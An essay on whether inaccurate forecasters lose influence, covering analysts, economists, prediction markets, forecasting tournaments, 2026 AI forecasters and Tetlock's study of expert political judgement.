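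Employers may have good reason to keep bold analysts. Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate on average than forecasts that stayed close to the crowd, and that analysts with better records and more experience were more likely to make them. Experienced analysts who depart from the consensus often know something about the company, while beginners who do so may just be gambling. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, found signs of such gambling in data from 1991 to 2007. Analysts who were behind their rivals partway through the year were more likely than the leaders to make bolder forecasts in the rest of it, and the pattern was stronger among the inexperienced. Brokerages might therefore be right to judge a bold forecast partly by who made it.

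### After the 2003 settlement

In the 2003 Global Settlement, large investment banks agreed with US regulators to separate their research from their investment banking. The reform was supposed to stop banks from rewarding analysts for flattering clients. Before it, bias could help analysts keep their jobs as well as get promoted. Ke and Yu (2006), whose data end in June 2000, found that analysts who issued biased forecasts were less likely to be fired.

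The settlement didn't end the rewards for bias. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) studied analysts who cover banks and so make forecasts about potential employers. Their first forecast of the year for a bank that might hire them was relatively optimistic, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which presumably helped the bank beat expectations. They didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more reputable bank.

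According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, finance professor Oya Altinkiliç found that analysts whose reports were overly optimistic, too bold, or copied from earlier reports and company news were less likely to move up and more likely to move down. Top banks punished them the most, perhaps because those banks had more reputation to lose. This seems to contradict Hong and Kubik's finding that optimism helped analysts' careers, but Hong and Kubik measured how often an analyst was above the consensus, which could include many forecasts only slightly above it. A bank might like an analyst who is usually a little more optimistic than the rest and still punish one whose optimism becomes embarrassing.

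For *Throwing in the towel*, Lee, Aleksanyan and colleagues (2023) interviewed analysts, investors, sales staff and company representatives about recommendations that went wrong, such as a "buy" on a stock that then plunged. Analysts were reluctant to give up on a failing recommendation, especially soon after making it or when they were known for covering the stock. When they did, they usually moved to "hold" and avoided taking another strong position for a while. Failures hurt their confidence more when caused by their own faulty analysis than by something unforeseeable. Lee and colleagues think that abandoning a bold, high-profile call can also damage an analyst's reputation.

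Interviews can't show how many analysts lost jobs or clients, so they don't establish whether the penalty for inaccuracy is as large as it was in the 1980s. But they do suggest a loss of influence that job records would miss. An analyst who keeps the same job but stops saying "buy" or "sell" has less influence, at least for a time, because a "hold" gives clients little reason to act.

### Economists who stray from the consensus

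Economists who forecast growth and interest rates often work under different incentives. Many of them talk to the press as part of their job, and an economist who runs a consultancy needs potential clients to have heard of it. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) used *Business Week*'s annual survey, which included 118 economists between 1971 and 1992, to test whether these incentives affect forecasts. Lamont reasoned that if forecasters cared only about accuracy, their age shouldn't affect how far they strayed from the consensus.

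But the economists became more extreme as they got older. For every additional ten years of experience, their forecasts of economic growth moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), a noticeable difference when growth is often only 2 or 3%. Their forecasts also became less accurate. The change was concentrated in 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves, while those who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont argues that owners want publicity more than employees do, and that radical forecasts attract it.

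Lamont measured economists' forecasts but did not track their income, clients or press coverage after they were wrong. The magazine's conclusion that bad predictions hurt a forecaster less than good ones help may be true, but his study does not test it. The economists behaved as if errors did them little harm, but they could have been mistaken about that, or they could have simply grown more stubborn.

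Other surveys only partly support Lamont. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradicted Lamont's. He suggested that a difference in method between the two surveys could explain this. Publicity is a plausible explanation, because the Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made each forecast, so an unusual forecast can't make anyone famous. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey, which prints each economist's name and employer next to the forecast. They found no tendency for forecasters to become more extreme with age. But independent forecasters made more extreme predictions than those at banks and securities firms, which supports the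 part of Lamont's theory about publicity.

Mitchell and Pearce also found that most of the economists forecast less accurately than a simple prediction that interest rates or exchange rates would stay the same. The economists' errors didn't reduce their influence, as measured by their place in the survey. The *Journal* told Mitchell and Pearce that it doesn't choose participants by past performance, and that it wants a broad range of people along with the chief economists of major financial institutions.

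The contrast with stock analysts is partly due to who tracks the forecasts. A brokerage has money at stake and can compare its analysts with others covering the same companies, while a newspaper can fill its survey with economists who have important jobs. Bold forecasts may also be more valuable from analysts, who can learn things about one company that competitors have missed. Economists mostly work from the same public statistics, so a forecast far from the consensus is less likely to reflect better information.

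### Why calling a crash can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement, although audiences tend to be impressed by it. Extreme events are rare, so someone who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecasters who overreact to what they see predict extreme events more often, and are therefore more likely to be among the few who get one right.

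As a made-up example, suppose that 100 economists each predict every year whether there will be a crash, and that crashes happen one year in ten. Eighty are careful and predict a crash in 5% of years. The other twenty are reckless and predict one in 40% of years. For simplicity, assume that none of them has any real ability to foresee a crash. In the long run, the careful economists are wrong in 14% of years and the reckless ones in 42%.

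Suppose a crash then occurs. About four of the 80 careful economists (5%) will have predicted it, along with about eight of the 20 reckless ones (40%). The reckless economists make up a fifth of the profession but two-thirds of those who predicted the crash. If a second crash follows, about three reckless economists will have predicted both, and probably no careful ones. A second correct prediction would convince most audiences that the forecaster has unusual skill, but it makes it even more likely that the forecaster is reckless.

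The conclusion depends on no economist having much skill at predicting crashes. If the careful economists could foresee 20% of crashes, 16 of the 80 would call the first one, twice the number of reckless economists who called it. A correct call would still be a slightly bad sign, because the reckless would make up a third of those who were right but only a fifth of all the economists. If the careful economists could foresee half of all crashes, a correct call would be a good sign. So the argument applies best to events that experts predict badly, like financial crises.

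Denrell and Fang also looked at forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the economist who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six in all, had the worst overall record, with forecasts that were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also mentions Sung Won Sohn, who ranked first in the last period studied after correctly predicting high inflation. Sohn credited an intuition from visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

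The finance site Daily Speculations criticizes the data for covering only mid-2002 to mid-2005. It also objects that the result is partly inevitable, since people who make many extreme forecasts will have large errors when most outcomes are ordinary. That is more or less Denrell and Fang's point, so it doesn't refute them, but it does mean three fairly calm years are a poor test. Extreme forecasters might have looked better in a sample that included the 2008 financial crisis. The survey data also can't show whether the economists who made these lucky calls gained influence from them.

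A forecaster who is certain to be worse than a rival can still look better if people check only the extreme cases. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts exactly that, which is the best anyone can do. An "extremist" knows it too but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

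| Average error | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Overall, the extremist's errors are about four times as large as a good forecaster's, but they are smaller when the outcome is large enough to make the news. Very large outcomes usually involve a big random increase, which a good forecaster cannot anticipate and the extremist allows for by accident.

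Public scrutiny of forecasts often begins with a disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that checks its forecast only after running out of strawberries by midday. A forecaster who expects this has a reason to exaggerate the chance of extreme events, because nobody checks if nothing happens and the forecaster looks wise if disaster comes. Failing to predict a disaster can have much worse consequences for the forecaster. Lerch and colleagues cite the Italian seismologists who went on trial for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each, although the scientists were later acquitted.

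Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For an economist who predicted the last crash, that means finding every crash they predicted and counting how many happened.

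## Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

Prediction markets automatically reduce the influence of traders who are wrong, whereas an inaccurate stock analyst keeps their influence until an employer acts, which is often slow to happen. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. Traders who are wrong lose money, so they have less with which to move the price next time.

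### How a losing bet reduces a trader's influence

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out how much influence a trader loses. They assume that everyone follows the Kelly rule, which picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. Someone who thinks an event is likelier than the price implies should bet on it with this share of their wealth:

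share to stake = (belief − price) / (1 − price)

A trader who thinks the event is less likely than the price implies bets a share of their wealth against it, equal to (price − belief) / price. The two sides balance only when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose two traders have $100 each. One believes an event has a 95% chance of happening and the other believes it has a 60% chance, so the price is 77.5 cents.

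| | Believes 95% | Believes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $77.78 on the event | $22.58 against it |
| Money if the event happens | $122.58 | $77.42 |
| Money if it does not | $22.22 | $177.78 |

If the event doesn't happen, the confident trader's share of the money falls from 50% to about 11%. If the two then bet on a similar event without changing their minds, the price will be about 64%, close to the cautious trader's estimate.

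A correct call would have raised the confident trader's share only to 61%, and it would take five correct calls in a row to make up for the one miss. This penalty follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that either trader is equally likely to have the right probability. One trader gave the event a 5% chance of failing, and the other gave it a 40% chance. The failure is therefore eight times as likely if the cautious trader is right, so the observer should now give the confident trader a one in nine chance, or 11%, of being right. The confident trader will still end up with most of the money, despite occasional large losses, if similar events happen more than about 82% of the time.

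Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about an event that had a 50% chance of happening each time. The price still closely followed how often the event had happened, because money kept moving to the traders whose beliefs fitted the results. The researchers also proved that such a market can't do much worse than its best trader. They score each forecast with a penalty of ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened. Over any number of events, the market's total penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is about 4.6, the same as the penalty for giving a 1% chance to a single event that then happens.

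### What real markets do differently

Many traders think the Kelly rule is too risky and bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount. If both traders in the example bet half of it, the confident one would still have about 31% of the money after the wrong forecast. Traders can also bring in outside money. If the confident trader bet the full Kelly amount, lost, and used their salary to bring the account back up to $100, their share would recover to 36% without a correct forecast. The winner might also take the profits and stop trading, and the price would then no longer reflect the more accurate belief.

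Limits on bets have a similar effect. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/15/22* (2022) that PredictIt, a political betting site, allowed at most 5,000 traders in a market and $850 from each. Once a trader reaches the $850 limit, getting richer gives them no more influence over the price.

Successful forecasters may also choose profit over public influence. The trade publication InGame reports that the growth of prediction markets has led Rufus Peabody, a highly regarded sports bettor, to take his college football rankings private after publishing them for 14 years. He may influence prices more than ever, but football fans will no longer see his forecasts.

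The biggest difference between pundits and prediction-market traders is that pundits don't have to trade. Intrade, an Irish site where people could bet on almost anything, closed in 2013 after pressure from financial regulators and a sharp fall in business. Above the Law quotes a *Washington Post* writer who regretted the closure and admitted to relying on vague predictions, "full of qualifications", whereas Intrade's traders had to commit themselves. But the site only took money from people who chose to use it. For columnists who didn't, it could at most give readers a public number to compare with the column.

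Journalists didn't always treat prediction market odds as probabilities. WFSU's *Add Its Own Demise To Intrade's List Of Blown Calls* (2013) counts Intrade's odds on Barack Obama's health care law as a miss because they favoured the Supreme Court striking it down, and the court upheld it. One such result is weak evidence of how accurate a market, or any other forecaster, is.

### From scores to selection and paid work

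Forecasting tournaments use scores instead of money. Dardaman and Gupta describe the best-known one in *Asking Better Questions* (2023). IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran this four-year competition on geopolitical and economic questions starting in 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers and grouped the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. Their entry won easily, even against intelligence analysts.

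High scores can lead to paid work. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has advised investment banks, the World Economic Forum and the US State Department's training institute. The forecasting site Metaculus paid ten of its Pro Forecasters to forecast 100 questions, according to its *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*. Metaculus (2023) advertised a contest with the hedge fund Bridgewater that offered $25,000 in prizes and possible opportunities at the firm. In these settings, a forecaster who is often confident and wrong falls in the rankings and loses the chance of a job.

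Selecting people by their past scores seems to produce better forecasts. ForecastBench, a project that compares human and AI forecasters, uses an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.10 and 0.14. The superforecasters had earned their title in earlier competitions, so luck on these questions can't easily explain their lead.

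AI systems provide similar evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 forecasting bots trailed a team of ten professionals by about 12 points per question, while a team of only the ten best bots trailed by 0.26. Some of those ten bots may have been lucky, but a difference this large suggests that leaving out bad forecasters greatly improves an average.

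Keeping a record can also discourage forecasters from changing their minds. Lukyanov (2026, *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*) shows in a theoretical model that forecasters who are paid for their reputation may stick to their first answer after seeing evidence against it, because revising it makes them look less able.

### Do accurate forecasters reach the public?

Accuracy made at least one forecaster famous. In 2008, Nate Silver, blogging as Poblano, predicted that Hillary Clinton would win the Indiana primary by 2 points and lose North Carolina by 17. Others overwhelmingly disagreed, but she won by 1 and lost by 15, and people immediately rushed to find out how he had done it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Silver then called 49 of the 50 states correctly in the general election, and the *New York Times* began licensing his site in 2010, according to Front Office Sports'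 *ABC Shuttering FiveThirtyEight Amid Disney Layoffs*.

Because of the selection effect, one famous success can't show how often accuracy is rewarded. Silver's early fame also came from contradicting everyone else. A forecaster who was equally accurate about results everyone expected would probably have attracted less attention.

Dardaman and Gupta write that many top forecasters are "relative unknowns without media presence", and that established experts have little reason to risk their position by making falsifiable claims. Alexander similarly complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that many people now make predictions with probabilities, but pundits don't. These are the impressions of people who would like forecasting to be more popular, and nobody seems to have measured how much media attention or policy influence forecasters gain when their predictions are scored. Still, it's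 hard to name many superforecasters who regularly appear on television.

Newspapers have been more willing to quote markets. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* both featured PredictIt's estimates. But this gives influence to the market price rather than to individual traders, and readers don't learn which traders were right.

Policymakers may have practical reasons for ignoring forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) points out that the probability of one outcome often isn't much help with a decision. People also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change it. A pundit with a vivid story at least appears to explain this, even if their record is poor.

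### Scorekeepers for people who never signed up

Tournaments cover only people who enter them. Several projects have instead tried to grade pundits without asking them first, and most have been short-lived. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski writes in Idle Words' *Wrong Tomorrow* (2009) that he looked for a site that did this and found that one, Punditwatch, had "died a quiet death" the previous September. He launched a replacement that let anyone submit predictions. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Wrong Tomorrow* (2009), warned that people might submit only a pundit's wackiest 1% of predictions, and that pundits who noticed they were being tracked would probably make their claims harder to test.

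The Pundit Accountability Project collected video clips of pundits' predictions. Its press release, quoted in The Nation's *Pundit Accountability Project*, said that the 23 pundits on its initial list were typically "the ones who have been most consistently wrong". A list chosen this way can embarrass the people on it, but it can't show whether they are worse at forecasting than anyone else.

*Pundit Tracker* (2013) describes the better method that PunditTracker used. Users rated how likely each prediction seemed when the pundit made it, and a correct call earned more credit if most users had thought it unlikely. Misses counted too, so a pundit couldn't get a good grade just by predicting a crash every year. After 25 graded calls, the pundit received a letter from A to F, with C as the average. The site mostly left out older political and financial predictions, because users who knew what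 had happened couldn't fairly judge how unlikely a prediction had seemed. Its founders admitted they didn't yet know whether the grades predicted future accuracy, since the A and F pundits would both move towards a C if punditry was mostly luck.

The same article predicted that PunditTracker would really matter once the media used it to question guests or decide whom to book. The site later stopped operating, and there is no public evidence that any broadcaster used its grades for either purpose.

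Mother Jones' *Nobody Really Cares About Political Predictions* (2012) helps explain why these projects struggle. It argues that even other political journalists give pundits no credit for being right, because they privately think politics is too chaotic to predict. Its writer was curious about his own accuracy but refused to go through a year of old posts to check it, and doubted anyone else had a reason to.

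The scorekeepers that survive tend to do something easier than scoring other people's forecasts. PolitiFact's *PunditFact* has published more than 1,300 ratings of commentators' claims, but it mainly checks statements of fact, which a journalist can investigate immediately. Others grade their own forecasts. The annual State of AI Report lists 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Publishing the misses is admirable, though the report's writers choose the questions and do the grading.

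A public record of forecasts also has to remain available. ABC News closed FiveThirtyEight in 2025, and in *Disney erased FiveThirtyEight*, its founder, Nate Silver, describes trying to open one of his old articles on the site and landing on ABC's home page instead.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI could make grading much cheaper, partly because AI systems have become good forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Harford wrote in October that the best specialised system scored 68.8 and the superforecasters 68.9. In the Metaculus tournaments, the best bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026, the gap had shrunk to 0.26, far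 too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that the ForecastBench comparison is fair. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty but agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems are partly copying prediction markets, because one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable.

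These objections don't apply equally to all the evidence. The Metaculus professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that an AI system less accurate than liquid prediction markets still improved on the market forecast when the two were combined, which couldn't happen if the system had only copied the market price. Alexander (2026) concluded by November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It remains worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

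### Could AI make grading routine?

Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes getting a forecast from an AI system in five minutes for $8. Such a system could replace the volunteers who rated predictions for PunditTracker. The AI could record its own probability whenever a pundit made a prediction, and the scorekeeper could later compare the two. The scorekeeper could also give each pundit an imaginary $100 to bet against the AI by the Kelly rule, so that anyone could see how much the pundit lost on a confident mistake.

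The AI would have to make its forecast when the original prediction is made. If asked today about a prediction from 2015, it may already know the outcome, which would bring back the hindsight problem. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superhuman accuracy that rest on questions with known answers.

AI can also search transcripts for predictions, though building a reliable tracker still takes work. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* proposes following experts whether or not they agree to it, and describes an attempt to build a tracker with an AI coding tool that proved too difficult for one sitting. The AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) already offers a similar service on a small scale, linking daily news to a list of dated claims about AI. It was still running in late November.

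Making forecasts easier to grade doesn't help much when pundits make almost no forecasts that can be graded. Metaxas and Leigh found so few falsifiable forecasts on Australian television that, even if one person had made them all, PunditTracker would not have had enough to grade that person. An AI could assign probabilities to vaguer statements, but pundits could object that those probabilities weren't what they meant.

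Audiences would also have to care about the grades. Alexander is pessimistic, because people with excellent AI advisers on their phones still repeat false claims that the AI would immediately correct. He noticed the same tendency in himself. When he asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, which his allies were spending heavily to bring about, they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided they were probably not good at that kind of question. He had some reason to, since superforecasters have a poor record on AI, but he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the AI forecasters' answer the first time it really challenged his views.

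## Tetlock's study of political experts

Projects like PunditTracker could grade only the forecasts that pundits chose to make publicly, which were few and mostly vague. Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by writing the questions himself. From the mid-1980s until 2003, he asked 284 experts to estimate the likelihood of various political and economic outcomes, and he reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book supports only part of what people often cite it to prove, which is that famous pundits are usually wrong and face no consequences for it.

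### How the study worked

The experts came from universities, politics, business and journalism, and Tetlock promised them anonymity. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. A typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, so ratings of 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Most questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

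Accounts of the study's size differ. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts, while Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, reports 82,361 predictions. The larger number is probably a count of individual ratings and the smaller one is probably a count of questions answered, since dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,500.

Tetlock compared the experts with several simple benchmarks. One, the "dart-throwing chimp," gave each outcome a 33% chance, and another always predicted more of the same. He also compared them with statistical models, Berkeley undergraduates, and experts answering questions outside their own fields.

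In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), a written debate about the study, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner say that the average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the rule. The statistical models beat everyone. The experts beat the undergraduates but were hardly any better in their own fields than outside them. They were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they considered 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time.

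The chimp comparison became famous, and the politician Michael Gove cited the book during the Brexit campaign as a reason to doubt experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) object in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study never showed experts to be no better than chimps. They also scored some old forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. These small side exercises are weak evidence, but they suggest that the value of expertise depends on the subject.

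Tetlock's choice of questions also made the experts look worse. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Tetlock left out questions that experts would find too easy. The results therefore show that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but provide little evidence about questions on which they all agree.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts were consistently better than others because of how they thought, not because of their politics, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock called the two styles of thinking "hedgehog" and "fox", labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, such as Marxism or free-market economics, and apply it everywhere. Foxes know many small things, borrow ideas from different traditions and put up with contradictions. Most people are somewhere in between.

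Tetlock called experts who relied on one big idea hedgehogs and those who drew on many ideas foxes. Hedgehogs were much more likely than foxes to call an outcome certain or impossible. As a group they did worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes also beat a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term questions in their own fields. Tetlock thinks their knowledge helped them find reasons for increasingly extreme predictions.

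The worst errors came from experts who expected dramatic change. *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock's newspaper article about the book, describes ten-year forecasts by "boomsters" and "doomsters". On average, the boomsters gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% of them happened. The doomsters gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and 12% of them happened. If every forecast had matched those averages, the boomsters' Brier score would have been about 0.38 and the doomsters' about 0.44. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

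### Was fame the only predictor of error?

CNNMoney's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reported that Tetlock had found "but one consistent differentiator: fame". Marquette Law School similarly called fame the only consistent predictor, with famous experts doing worse than unknown ones. Fame can't have been the only one, because thinking style predicted accuracy too. Begley's article calls fame the best predictor, but also says that knowing who is likely to be right comes down to cognitive style.

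The book's own figures are more modest. In a passage that Stafforini reproduces in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, Tetlock reports that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident than other experts (a correlation of .37) and less in the limelight (.28). A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

A correlation of .28 leaves room for many exceptions. If balance and prominence both followed a bell curve, about 59% of the more balanced half of the experts would also be in the less prominent half, compared with 50% if the two traits were unrelated. The equivalent figure for the link between balance and lower overconfidence is 62%. A producer who booked only prominent experts would get somewhat more one-sided thinkers than by booking at random, but would still get plenty of balanced ones.

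Neither figure directly compares fame with error. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, says that media prominence also went with overconfidence. That is closer to the popular claim but not the same, because overconfidence is only one source of error. An overconfident expert who always says 90% can pick the right outcome as often as a calibrated one who always says 70%.

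Tetlock himself has encouraged the simpler version. In his newspaper article, he says that hedgehogs make more mistakes "but they pile up more hits on Google", and that the qualities that make foxes accurate also make them less popular. This is a reasonable summary of the averages, but it doesn't mean that a famous expert is probably a bad one.

### Why prominent experts are more overconfident

The most obvious explanation is that the media select confident people. Tetlock asks us to imagine a producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup, which makes better television than the other's view that coups are rare and the most likely outcome is more of the same. Tetlock also told WNYC Studios that producers like to put a liberal hedgehog against a conservative one and "let the sparks fly". The explanation is plausible and fits the early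 advantage that confident people had in Tenney and colleagues' experiments. But the correlation alone can't show that producers are responsible, because confident experts may also try harder to get on television.

Fame could also make people overconfident. An expert whom journalists call every week may start to believe the flattering introductions or get into the habit of exaggerating. Tetlock writes in the book that causality "surely flows in both directions", but in both of his examples the overconfidence comes first, and it leads experts to attract attention or seek it. To find out whether fame increases overconfidence, researchers would have to measure the same people before and after they became well known.

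The forecasts were anonymous, so the experts had no audience to impress. If prominent experts were overconfident even then, that suggests they weren't just performing for the public. Tetlock also considered the excuse that some hedgehogs say bold things only to please reporters. According to LeCompte, this motive was unrelated to either thinking style or accuracy.

The most relevant explanation here is that errors go unpunished. Tetlock's article says that people who claim too much "rarely pay penalties for being wrong", and cites the attention they get as evidence. But the amount of attention an expert gets doesn't show how it changes after a mistake. Suppose a hedgehog appears on television 40 times a year and drops to 20 after a terrible forecast, while a fox appears 10 times every year. The hedgehog still appears twice as often as the fox, even though it lost half its appearances because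 of the error.

Tetlock's results are at most indirect evidence on whether experts lose influence after being wrong. The forecasts were anonymous, and no producer, reader or employer ever saw them, so nobody could punish an expert for a failed one. A direct test would need forecasts that the experts made in public. If the media severely punished error, the most error-prone experts probably wouldn't get so much attention. But these experts may have been much vaguer in public than in their answers to Tetlock, which would have left the media few clear errors to punish.

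Prominent experts seem to think that a visible track record would reduce their influence. In the Cato Unbound debate, the economist Robin Hanson says that Tetlock had to promise experts anonymity to get them to take part. Tetlock and Gardner explain that a famous columnist would refuse an open forecasting contest because a bad score would do serious damage, and even a good one might disappoint readers who expected far better. The experts may be overestimating the danger. Hanson had heard that a large media firm in Washington abandoned a project to collect pundits' records because readers supposedly weren't interested.

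### What experts said when they were wrong

Tetlock went back to the experts after their forecasts had failed and found that they rarely said they had simply been wrong. He grouped their explanations into seven defences. Many of the experts had expected Canada to break up, so this table gives an invented example of how one of them might have used each defence.

| Defence | Imaginary example |
|---|---|
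| The conditions weren't met | I meant that Canada would break up if talks with Quebec failed completely |
| An outside shock interfered | Nobody could have foreseen what the economy would do |
| It almost happened | The separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point |
| Wrong on timing | Quebec will still leave, just later than I said |
| Politics is unpredictable | No one can forecast these things, so my miss proves nothing |
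| It was the right mistake | It was better to worry too much about this than too little |
| Bad luck | Unlikely things sometimes happen |

Some of these excuses are valid. The referendum was close, and anyone who gives well-calibrated 90% forecasts will be wrong one time in ten. Winston Churchill insisted that the disastrous Gallipoli campaign of the First World War had almost worked, and some historians agree with him. An excuse becomes suspicious when experts accept it only for themselves, and LeCompte reports that experts were reluctant to let their rivals claim near misses.

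Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did, although both groups were about equally likely to dispute whether a forecast had failed at all. To measure the effect on their beliefs, Tetlock asked experts, before the outcome was known, how likely it would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much the result should change their confidence. After a miss, hedgehogs changed their confidence by only 19% of the calculated amount, and foxes by 59%. After a correct forecast, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes.

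For example, an expert might be 75% sure of a theory that gives an event an 80% chance, while the rival theory gives it a 30% chance.

| | Confidence in the theory if the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 89% | 46% |
| Typical hedgehog | 86% | 70% |
| Typical fox | 83% | 58% |

Hedgehogs took nearly full credit for their correct forecasts and hardly noticed their wrong ones. In some of Tetlock's exercises, they became even more confident after being wrong. Experts also tended to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' as less accurate, so some may have sincerely believed they had no mistake to admit.

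Tetlock thinks that hedgehogs who keep believing a theory after a failed forecast often keep their audience too, because they usually belong to a political or intellectual movement whose members help them come up with excuses. In his book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq responded when nobody found weapons of mass destruction. Some said the weapons would still turn up, and others that it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein. But Tetlock didn't measure whether such excuses persuaded anyone. In McMahon and Rholes's experiments, an imaginary central bank gained nothing by blaming its errors on unforeseeable shocks instead of its own mistakes.

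### The case for hedgehogs

Churchill warned about Nazi Germany as early as 1933, when most British politicians and intellectuals thought coexistence was possible. He was just as adamant that India should not govern itself, and once compared Gandhi to Hitler. People remember the first judgement much better than the second. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, even though their "batting averages" were worse than the foxes'.

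This is partly a result of making more extreme forecasts, which is why a spectacular success can be a sign of poor judgement, as Denrell and Fang argued about economists. But a society might still want some forecasters like this, because a correct warning could be valuable enough to be worth many false ones.

Tetlock tested several versions of this defence by changing the scoring. He gave extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100%, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and gave partial credit for near misses. LeCompte reports that no reasonable bonus for bold hits made up for the hedgehogs' many bold misses. Credit for near misses helped them because they had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly generous credit closed the gap.

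When Tetlock asked experts to imagine detailed scenarios, foxes found so many of them believable that their probabilities could add up to well over 100%. Hedgehogs were better at dismissing scenarios that didn't fit their theory, and the limited evidence suggests that imagining scenarios hurt foxes' accuracy more than hedgehogs'.

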